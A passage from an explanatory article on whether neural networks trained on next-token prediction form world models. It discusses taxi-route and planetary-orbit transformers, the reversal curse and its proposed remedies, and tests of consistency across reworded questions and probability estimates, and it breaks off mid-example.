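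*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a network stores states close together if they allow the same next actions. Confusing these states does little damage, but a test that compares them can make a faithful and useful internal map look incoherent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, had found that models that pass the usual tests can have world models far less coherent than they appear.

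### Weak and strong readings of "world model"

Chawla and colleagues use a weak definition, under which a network has a world model if the hidden state of the process that generated the data can be reconstructed from the network's internal representation. A stricter definition also requires the network's predictions to depend on that representation. Othello-GPT meets both conditions, even though it computes the board with many local rules.

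A strong reading also requires the network to get the rules right in every position they cover. Balogh and Jelasity's soundness criterion is one precise version of this requirement, and all their chess models fail it. Othello-GPT fails it too, because even a 0.01% rate of illegal moves is too high. Other tests are needed to show whether a network can use its knowledge of the board for a new task, and whether chess networks look ahead.

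Sutskever's claim that good predictors represent the process behind a text requires only the weak reading, and the Othello experiments support it about as well as small experiments could. janus's ideal simulator has to match the rule that produces each next state, which is much closer to the strong reading. A perfect predictor of random Othello games would have to meet that requirement. The trained networks predict almost perfectly on average but still break the rules in some positions.

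*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) illustrates a different limit with two systems that have the same map of six places. Both can find every route, including routes that nobody has asked about before. When they receive reports of a different set of connections between those places, one draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. No number of questions about the original map would reveal this difference. Similarly, the experiments show that Othello-GPT uses a board it acquired in training, but they do not show that the trained network could work out the board of an unfamiliar game from its moves.

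## Planetary orbits and taxi routes

Othello-GPT learned an internal representation of the board and used it to make predictions. In two other studies, one on taxi routes and one on planetary orbits, Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa and several colleagues found networks that predicted almost perfectly but seemed to lack the structure behind their data.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes and wrote each one as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained transformers to predict the next direction, without giving them the map. Some models trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks.

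The models did well on the usual tests. The turn they rated most likely was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The shortest-route model found the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of points.

Legal next moves can be weak evidence, though. Vafa and colleagues proved that a model has recovered all the rules if it gets the legal next moves exactly right after every legal sequence, but a model that is nearly always right may have recovered very little. Suppose Connect Four is played until the board is full, with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A model that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts only legal moves in more than 99% of possible positions, because columns are seldom full.

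They therefore tested whether a model treats two taxi routes alike when both lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, since the same continuations are then open to both. In this test, which they called compression, they sampled continuations from the model after one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other, meaning that it gave every step a probability above 1%. A second test, distinction, used routes with different end points or destinations and checked whether the model accepted different continuations where the map requires it.

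Finally, the team forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

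The team also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have had to pass over other streets. Scattered errors don't explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

The shortest-route models failed after detours, but a perfect predictor of shortest routes could fail there too, because the source of the models' training data never produces a detour. Random walks can include almost any legal route, so a perfect predictor of them would pass all these tests. The random-walk model's failures are therefore errors of prediction.

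Those errors may be small, because compression is a strict test. A pair of routes fails if the model rejects even one sampled continuation. With 30 continuations per pair, half the pairs would fail if the model independently rejected each continuation with a probability of only 2.3%, since 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5.

### A good map and a lost position

*World Modeling in Transformers* reports that the random-walk model does contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could tell from the model's activations that the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the right move from the new position, compared with 8% when they used the representations of random intersections.

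On this account, the model fails because it loses track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can become the strongest, and the model may favor turns that are legal only at that other intersection. The signal for the current intersection is weakest when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such points make up 0.1% of those in the training data but 5.4% of those in the map-drawing test.

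The researchers also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The model represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. Its errors came later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence for their explanation, but it leaves much of the shortfall unexplained.

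That defense does not apply to the models trained on shortest routes. The same method reliably identified only 13% of intersections in one of them and 17% in the other.

### Training on more than the next token

Some researchers have tried to improve the map by changing what the model has to predict. One option is to predict several tokens ahead, as DeepSeek does alongside ordinary pretraining. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried this on the shortest taxi routes in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. Predicting eight tokens instead of one raised compression only from 0.108 to 0.114. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 72%.

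They also found that training a model to predict several steps ahead can teach it steps that never occur in the data. Suppose the training data contain only the paths A→C→E and B→D→E. A model trained to predict two steps ahead is rewarded for predicting E from A. Since D also leads to E, training can strengthen the step A→D. They observed this in a very small model. In larger networks trained on artificial street maps, predicting four tokens ahead made illegal shortcuts about six times as likely, though their probability was still only about 0.01%. Tying each long-range prediction to the internal state that the model later reaches reduced the problem and brought compression on the taxi routes to 0.143.

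In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. During training, a small extra network takes the model's state at one position and the next token, and predicts the model's state at the next position. The researchers proved that if both predictions are perfect, the model's state at each position must be a belief state, which ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee.

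On the random-walk routes, their method raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71. With 75% of turns replaced, it raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%, the same share as with predicting several tokens. Ordinary next-token training scored only 0.50 and 74% in the original study. Teoh's team went through the training data six times instead of once, so longer training may have improved the map at least as much as the new objective did.

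Another option is to train the model to predict the hidden state directly. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) reports that models trained to predict the state of a Rubik's Cube represented it better and relied more on that representation. This training requires someone to write down the true state at every step, which nobody can do for ordinary text.

### The inductive-bias probe

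The orbit study tested whether a predictor can use what it has learned for a new task. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a gravitational force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to many problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

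Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the planets' coordinates in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. The team then tested its inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations when the data allow several. One of their simpler examples is a walker on a line with five positions, who at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The probe has four steps:

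1. The researchers choose the states to test for, here the five positions.
2. They give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences of moves according to where the walker ends up.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on these examples and collect its predictions for new sequences.
4. They repeat this 100 times with new random labels, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

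From position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. A model that generalizes by position gives both sequences the same label every time. Respecting state measures how often such pairs get the same prediction. Distinguishing state measures how often sequences that end in different positions get different predictions. Both measures are necessary because a model that always answers 1 would respect state perfectly. On both measures, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

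A transformer trained on these walks scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. One trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same network with no pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to generalize by board position. The pretrained models tended to give the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves. Pretraining still helped with questions about the board. When fine-tuned to predict which color had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time and the one without pretraining 75%.

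The state of an orbit is continuous, so the researchers compared the transformer with an oracle given the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When two inputs had similar states, the oracle's predictions for them were similar, but the transformer's often weren't. The transformer also made similar predictions for inputs with very different states.

### Five laws of gravity

The researchers next fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data, on five samples of its predictions and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When they ran the search on predictions from a simple method that had the true masses and distances, it produced Newton's law for all five samples.

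They also tried three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to infer that. All three models date from 2025 and had been through post-training, so these results are little evidence about next-token prediction or about current models.

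### Whether the test is fair

A model may represent a force that fine-tuning fails to bring out, or even destroys. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment but left the pretrained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. The probe's output had a correlation above 0.9 with the inverse-square law on solar systems unlike the training data. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. Fine-tuning made the network discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as distance and speed, and rely on constants such as mass. This is consistent with the formulas that omitted distance.

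The probe's success does not show that the network uses forces to make its predictions. Over short time steps, a planet's acceleration is nearly a weighted sum of three successive positions. A linear probe might therefore recover the acceleration from any network that represents recent positions and predicts the next one well.

Another weakness of the force-law test is that a planet's path alone can't reveal how strong the force on it is. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path although the force on the heavy one is greater. Vafa and colleagues supplied the missing information by including two labeled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. But the transformer then had to learn a separate constant for each of a thousand orbits, while the comparison method received the masses directly. This doesn't explain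 all the failures, because the transformer also did badly when the researchers scaled the forces to the same maximum in every orbit, and when they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses.

### Kepler without Newton

Even if the test is fair, the loss may give a network no reason to represent forces. The simulated planets did not affect one another, and the researchers calculated their paths by solving Kepler's equation:

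E − e sin E = 2πt/P

Here e measures how elongated the ellipse is, P is the time the planet takes to complete an orbit, and t is the time since its closest approach to the star. Solving for the angle E gives the planet's position, x = a(cos E − e) and y = a√(1 − e²) sin E, where a is half the ellipse's longer diameter. This calculation doesn't use force. A predictor that worked out the ellipse and the timing from earlier positions and continued the curve would have as low a loss as one that used Newton's law.

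Newton's law can predict the next position from the last two:

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM rₜ Δt²/|rₜ|³

In this formula, r is the planet's position relative to the star, M is the star's mass and Δt is the time between observations. On a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the last two positions might be (1, 0) and (0.9801, 0.1987). Newton's formula then gives (0.9209, 0.3894) for the next position, and continuing the circle gives (0.9211, 0.3894). The difference is far smaller than the 0.014-unit bins into which the orbit study rounded its coordinates.

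Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tested which method a transformer learns. They first criticized the orbit study for using 7,000 separate tokens per coordinate, because an untrained network has no information about which tokens stand for neighboring places. Even after training, the model represented the places only roughly, which makes distances, and so forces, hard to compute. Liu's team instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors did not build up.

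A network given up to 100 earlier positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and forces less well (about 0.9). A network given only two positions represented forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The networks with more context predicted better, so in this experiment the better predictor relied less on Newton's law. The two-position result depends on a simplification, which is that GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, was the same for every orbit. In the original study the stars had different masses, so two positions would not have been enough to predict the third.

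This counts against the claim that good prediction forces a model to discover the law that generated its data. Newton's law explains why planets move in ellipses, but for these orbits a predictor needs only the ellipse. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the question is whether AI has made the leap from prediction to world models so far, which leaves open whether it could. Learning the law might help with different data. If the planets noticeably pulled on one another, their paths would not be exact ellipses, and a predictor that represented the forces between them could have a lower loss than one that only fitted curves.

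## The reversal curse

Just as the planetary networks predicted orbits well without relying on Newton's law, a language model can predict sentences about a fact and still fail to use that fact in a differently ordered sentence. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" A language model trained only on sentences that put her name first usually can't. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

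### Invented celebrities

The team needed facts that could not be in any model's training data, so they had GPT-4 make up people and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They sorted the facts into three groups of 30. In one group the name always came before the description, and in another the description always came first. The third group's facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed. The team wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact for each order it appeared in. They fine-tuned base versions of GPT-3 on this text, then asked in new wordings about the facts that had appeared in only one order. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters.

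| Order in training | Correct when the question has the same order | Correct when the question has the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because it is harder to reproduce a whole description exactly than a name.

A model with no correct answers might still have given the right names a higher probability. The team therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no detectable difference across 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes. Other training settings, a dataset of 40,000 documents and a different model family did not help either.

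The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt rather than only in the training data. The team gave GPT-3 three worked examples, then a statement in one order, and asked for the reverse. Every size of the model, down to 350 million parameters, answered more than 96% of these questions correctly.

### Real facts

To test GPT-4 on real facts, the researchers asked it to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. This gave 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs. They then asked GPT-4 ten times to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity at least once in only 33% of cases. For example, GPT-4 could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

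This comparison exaggerates the asymmetry, because the list contains only pairs for which GPT-4 had already answered the easier question correctly. Post-training might also have made the model reluctant to discuss private individuals, but that can't explain why Llama-1 base models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Since nobody outside OpenAI could check how often GPT-4's training text mentioned the parents first, Berglund and colleagues called their conclusions from this test tentative.

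Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ran a broader test on 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each connecting two people or things. Their direct questions give the one the article mentions first and ask for the other. Their reverse questions do the opposite, such as asking which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). They concentrated on facts that a model could supply when given the article's preceding text, since such facts are evidently stored in its weights.

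On these facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones when it had to reply immediately. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. Rewording the questions made no significant difference. When GPT-5 could write out its reasoning first, the gap fell from nine percentage points to two.

The nine-point gap is far smaller than GPT-4's, but it was measured on different facts, and other pages may well state many of these Wikipedia facts in the opposite order. Models still fail almost completely in tests with new facts, where researchers control the order. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned the base version of the 2025 model Gemma 3 4B on invented facts by ordinary next-token training, and its accuracy on the reversed questions was close to 0%. Recent models thus seem to do better on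 real facts mainly because they have more text to learn from and can reason before answering, while the way they learn a single sentence has not obviously changed.

The test on Wikipedia facts also had multiple-choice versions, in which reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it. But multiple-choice options put the possible answers in the prompt, so a model can go through the listed bands and recall the club for each, which is the order in which it learned the association. Writing out reasoning may help for the same reason, if the model names some candidates and checks each one.

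### What left-to-right training rewards

Training a model on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" makes the film more probable after the name, but the model never has to predict the name from the film in that sentence. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about the film to the network's representation of Barrington, without adding information about Barrington to its representation of the film. Adding both would help with later questions, but the update depends only on predictions in the current sentence.

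A rival explanation is that the models haven't learned that some relations, such as "father" and "son", are inverses of each other. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, distinguished between the two explanations by training small networks from scratch on text about invented families. For most families, the text included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For 500 test families, it included only one sentence of each pair.

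For each test family, the training text stated the relationship only in the form "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the order of the training sentence, from A to B. With suitable amounts of data, the networks answered over 95% of such questions correctly. They did far worse on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the stated relation but goes from B to A. The networks had therefore learned what "father" and "son" imply about each other, and failed because of the order. The text also gave each person's job in both orders, and for jobs the gap almost vanished. The sentences came from a handful of templates, so the numbers may not carry over to ordinary text.

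### A proof for a one-layer network

Two theoretical papers derive the curse for simplified single-layer transformers. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves that the probability of B after A approaches 1 during training, while the probability of A after B never rises above random guessing. Training strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. Simulations showed the same failure in networks with much smaller internal vectors than the proof assumes.

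Ma, Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (February 2026) by studying the end result of training. Their network learns about couples, such as Alice and her husband Bob. A prompt consists of a person and a relation, and the network scores each possible answer by adding two weights, one from the person and one from the relation. They proved that if the training data contain only sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob", the network gives "Alice" exactly the same score as every other wife when it has to name Bob's wife.

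The proof relies on the tendency of gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, to approach the weights that fit the data with the smallest nuclear norm. This norm is low when the columns of a weight table are mixtures of a few shared patterns. In an example with one couple, ignoring the relation words, the training sentence requires a weight from Alice to Bob, say 1. If the other three weights in the table for the two names are 0, its norm is 1. A weight of 1 from Bob to Alice would raise the norm to 2 without improving the fit, so that weight stays at 0.

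The remedy that the team calls an identity bridge is to add sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The network now also needs a weight from each name to itself, say 2, and the table becomes:

| | From Alice | From Bob |
|---|---|---|
| To Alice | 2 | w |
| To Bob | 1 | 2 |

The norm is √17 ≈ 4.12 at w = 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 at w = 1. The smallest solution therefore includes a link from Bob to Alice that was not learned directly from any sentence. The relation word supplies the rest by favoring wives over husbands. This works in the proof because "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite internal vectors, an idealization of what networks learn.

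The researchers tested the remedy on a real model, Llama 3.2 1B, by fine-tuning it on 100 invented couples. Accuracy on the reversed questions rose from about 0% to about 50%. Sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all, so the researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead, and to repeat the ordinary facts six times. With these sentences, the model also learned a shortcut of copying the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but about 10% for three-token names. The 50% figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose one of the training settings for its accuracy on these same questions.

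The result still matters for the theory because it shows that a model trained left to right can avoid the failure, even when the extra sentences never state a fact in the reverse order.

### Training in other directions

The more direct remedy is to train the network to predict A from B. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forward and reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the reversed copy. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

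A program that reverses training text has to keep names intact. If it reverses every token, "Daphne Barrington" becomes "Barrington Daphne", and the model learns to produce names backward. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) showed this with made-up pairs of a key and a value, each several tokens long. Forward questions give the key and ask for the value, and backward questions do the opposite.

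| Training method | Forward questions | Backward questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token prediction, plus a copy with all tokens reversed | 100% | 0% |
| Filling in blanks, with a fixed share of tokens hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Filling in blanks, with a randomly varying share hidden | 100% | 100% |

Hiding a fixed share of the text does badly because the model always sees most of the text, so it rarely has to produce a whole name without seeing part of it. On a harder task, recovering an invented person's full name from their birth date, the method that hides a varying share scored 68% and next-token prediction scored 0%.

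*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already found such a difference between existing models. GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%.

Masked diffusion models apply this method at a larger scale. They train on text with a random share of the tokens hidden, and generate text by filling in blanks in any order. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that this training does not obviously solve the problem. From the sentence "A is B", a diffusion model learns to fill in the blank in "___ is B", but the reverse question is "B is ___", where the answer is still A but comes after B instead of before it.

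In a one-layer model, the weight by which B supports the answer A does not depend on B's position, which affects only how much the blank attends to B. Training on "___ is B" therefore strengthens a weight that "B is ___" also uses. In small networks trained only on forward sequences, a diffusion model got between 34% and 56% of reversed questions right, while a left-to-right model got none. Mixing position information into each token's representation lowered accuracy on the shortest sequences from 43% to 12%, as the theory predicts.

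A model that reversed every statement would make new mistakes, because "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested for this with chains of three items, where each link points in one direction. A next-token model trained on copies with the names swapped confused the two directions 44% of the time. Marking the swapped copies with extra tokens eliminated this confusion, as did training a model to fill in blanks with a varying share of the text hidden.

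### One fact or two entries

A model that answers both ways might have stored one fact that it can read in either direction, or two separate associations, from A to B and from B to A. In April 2026, Coda-Forno and colleagues tried to determine which was the case for two remedies. One was a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. The other was a left-to-right model that sees a copy of the sentence with a part blanked out, then has to predict the complete sentence. When A is blanked out, B is still visible in the copy, so the model learns to predict A with B in view.

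The researchers first stopped blanking out A during training but kept all the other blanks. On the three datasets where they could run this test, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0%, from between 17% and 100%. The remedies thus worked only if the model was explicitly trained to predict A.

The researchers then compared the network's internal activity just before it answered the forward and reverse questions about the same fact. The two patterns were no more similar to each other than either was to the pattern for an unrelated fact, though they should have been if the network used one stored fact for both questions. The researchers also trained a linear probe to recognize the step from a fact to its reverse. In the left-to-right model, the probe could not distinguish this step from the step to an unrelated fact. In the blank-filling model, it confused the reverse with other facts about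 the same subject.

This evidence fits separate entries for the two directions. An intervention would give stronger evidence, for example by changing the forward entry and checking whether the reverse answer changed too. As the researchers note, a linear probe also can't rule out a more complicated link between the directions.

The theory of diffusion models supports the same conclusion. The weight that lets B support A as an answer is separate from the weight that lets A support B. In that theory, the forward and reverse questions share the association from B to A, but in different positions. A diffusion model learns associations in both directions because its training hides A in some examples and B in others.

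### The same fact in two sentences

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" are different strings. The rules of probability require the probabilities of all strings to add up to 1, but they don't require strings with the same meaning to have related probabilities. A model can therefore follow those rules perfectly and still complete the first sentence correctly but not the second.

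The rules do relate the beginning and the end of a single string, which means that a forward-trained model contains the reverse answer in a certain sense. Suppose that it has learned about 30 people, all equally likely to start a sentence. After Barrington's name it gives the description of the film's director a probability of 0.5, and after each of the other 29 names it gives that description 0.001. Among all name-first sentences that end with this description, the share that begins with Barrington is

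0.5 / (0.5 + 29 · 0.001) ≈ 0.95

A program that tried all 30 names and compared the results would find the director, but the model doesn't make this comparison in any single prediction. Kitouni and colleagues describe the general problem as a failure to learn the same joint distribution (the probability of each combination of A and B) in different orders. One can compute this distribution by predicting A and then B given A, or B and then A given B, and a model may be accurate in one order and useless in the other.

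What a perfect predictor must know depends on the text it predicts. If that text always puts the name before the description, a perfect predictor can give any answer to a prompt that puts the description first. The fine-tuning documents about invented celebrities contain no such prompts for the test facts, so a model could predict those documents perfectly and still score 0% on these prompts.

Ordinary English differs from such a source because people write facts in both orders. A perfect predictor of English would have to name Tereshkova after "The first woman to travel to space was", since many writers do, even if that sentence appears nowhere in a particular training collection. Berglund and colleagues argue that a fact stated in one order is more likely than a random combination to appear in the other, so a model that had learned this regularity would raise the probability of "B is A"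 after training on "A is B". GPT-3 did not, and its predictions were worse than they could have been on text from a source with that regularity.

Training does little to correct this, because rare sentences barely affect the average loss, as with the murderer's name in Sutskever's novel. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the curse persists in models trained on trillions of tokens because a few items appear very often in text and most appear rarely. Most facts are then common in one order at best. The data on Wikipedia facts fit this explanation. Given the original context, Gemini 3 Pro could complete 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. But when it was asked questions about the facts it could complete, without reasoning first, it answered correctly on 63% for the least visited pages and 85% for the most visited.

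The same reasoning suggests why models reverse facts in the prompt so well. Writers often mention a fact in one order and return to it in the other a few lines later, as when an article introduces Tereshkova and then writes about "the first woman in space". A model that couldn't connect the two would predict many documents less accurately, so training constantly rewards this skill. Training rewards connecting a sentence to a document the model processed long before only when that particular fact turns up again in the other order.

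### What a model of the fact would do

Sutskever argued for a stronger view of what good prediction requires, on which it leads networks to model the world behind the text. Someone who learns that two people are married can answer questions about either spouse, and if Sutskever is right, one would expect a network to represent the marriage too. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, hold a version of this view. They argue that a fact and its reverse contain the same information, and that the curse arises because a network fails to connect the Tom Smith it reads about, which it represents in its early layers, with the Tom Smith it has to predict, which it represents in its late layers.

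Their experiment supports the claim that this is the difficulty. They trained ordinary transformers on facts in which each person and relation had its own single token. The training data contained each fact in both directions for some people and in only one for others, and the networks had to supply the missing directions. Even with a single layer, the networks scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 1/2 if it always ranks second. Transformers could therefore learn that facts are reversible and apply this rule to facts they had seen in only one direction. The networks failed when the researchers gave people two-token names that partly overlapped with other people's names. The short names in the identity-bridge experiment may have helped for the same reason.

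The curse is therefore a fact about how current networks learn from names, not a limit on what next-token prediction can produce. It is still strong evidence against inferring a model of the world from accurate predictions alone. GPT-3 predicted Barrington's description without representing who directed the film, or at least not in a form that other sentences could use. Othello-GPT needs its board for every move, and each square matters to many different predictions, so training tests its representation in many ways, whereas a fact that occurs in one kind of sentence is tested in only one.

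Even a model that answers every such question correctly might store two associations instead of one fact, since the loss depends only on the answers. The compression argument gives some reason to expect a single entry. Picking out one person among a million takes about 20 bits, so storing a marriage in both directions takes about 40 bits where 20 could be enough. At the estimate by Morris and colleagues of 3.6 bits per parameter, that is about 11 parameters instead of 6, which adds up for a network storing billions of facts. The experiments that found two entries used at most a few thousand facts in any pretrained model, so there was little pressure on those networks to save space. Whether a network short of space would merge the two entries is an open question.

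## Contradictory answers from one model

Besides failing to reverse facts, language models can answer the same question differently when it is reworded, state probabilities that cannot all be right, and fail to combine facts they know separately. If good prediction requires a single model of the world, such contradictions suggest that a predictor is far from perfect. But people also contradict one another, and a perfect predictor of their text would have to reproduce those contradictions.

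### One question in several wordings

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues took questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics, and had GPT-4.1-mini reword each one several times. They discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. On a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time. The 13 models then answered every version without random sampling, so chance could not explain the differences between a model's answers.

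Average scores usually changed by less than five percentage points, but the results on many individual questions changed. Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on one factual test, both with the original wordings and by majority vote over all the wordings. The two methods gave different results on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses canceled out. In the table, a question has mixed results if different wordings led to different outcomes (right, wrong or, on the factual test, declined).

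| Model | Correct on school mathematics | Mixed results | Correct on short factual questions | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | 48% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83% | 32% | 1% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93% | 21% | 3% | 36% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 16% | 4% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 15% | 38% | 30% |

The smallest model counted as consistent on factual questions only because it got none of them right. Two different wrong answers count as the same outcome, so the actual rate of contradictory answers was probably higher than these figures.

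Some models would have answered about 30% more questions correctly if they had needed to get only one wording of each question right. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the models often have the knowledge but do not reliably retrieve it, though a model that guesses would also score higher with more attempts.

### A bet against 70% and 45%

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to rain tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, 45% to no rain. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 when that event happens, a bettor can sell the two tickets for 70 and 45 cents, collecting $1.15. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor keeps 15 cents whether or not it rains. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor could profit by buying both tickets instead.

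A set of bets that makes a profit in every case is a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it is coherent, meaning that it fits some single probability distribution. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain, the bettor has no guaranteed profit, even if it hardly ever rains.

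Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of tickets. If a model gives 70% to a claim and 45% to its negation, the bettor would sell half a $1 ticket on each and make 7.5 cents. This matches the 7.5 points each probability has to move to reach the nearest coherent pair, 62.5% and 37.5%.

In one test, 15 models estimated how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. Each model answered 14 questions on each of 100 cases, with a separate conversation for every question. The average guaranteed profit from exploiting a model's contradictions ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models were generally also more accurate.

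Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a different measure, based on a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. For an event and its negation with probabilities p and q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The pair 70% and 45% scores about 0.024, above the failure threshold of 0.01, which is roughly the score of the pair 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 52% of the pairs in one dataset and 58% in another.

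Newer models do much better on such simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model's probabilities for all the possible answers to a question typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. A harder test required the models to infer something that the prompt did not state. In one example, three newspapers with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. From the evidence, one of them has a 25.8% chance of being a careful source. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that source is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

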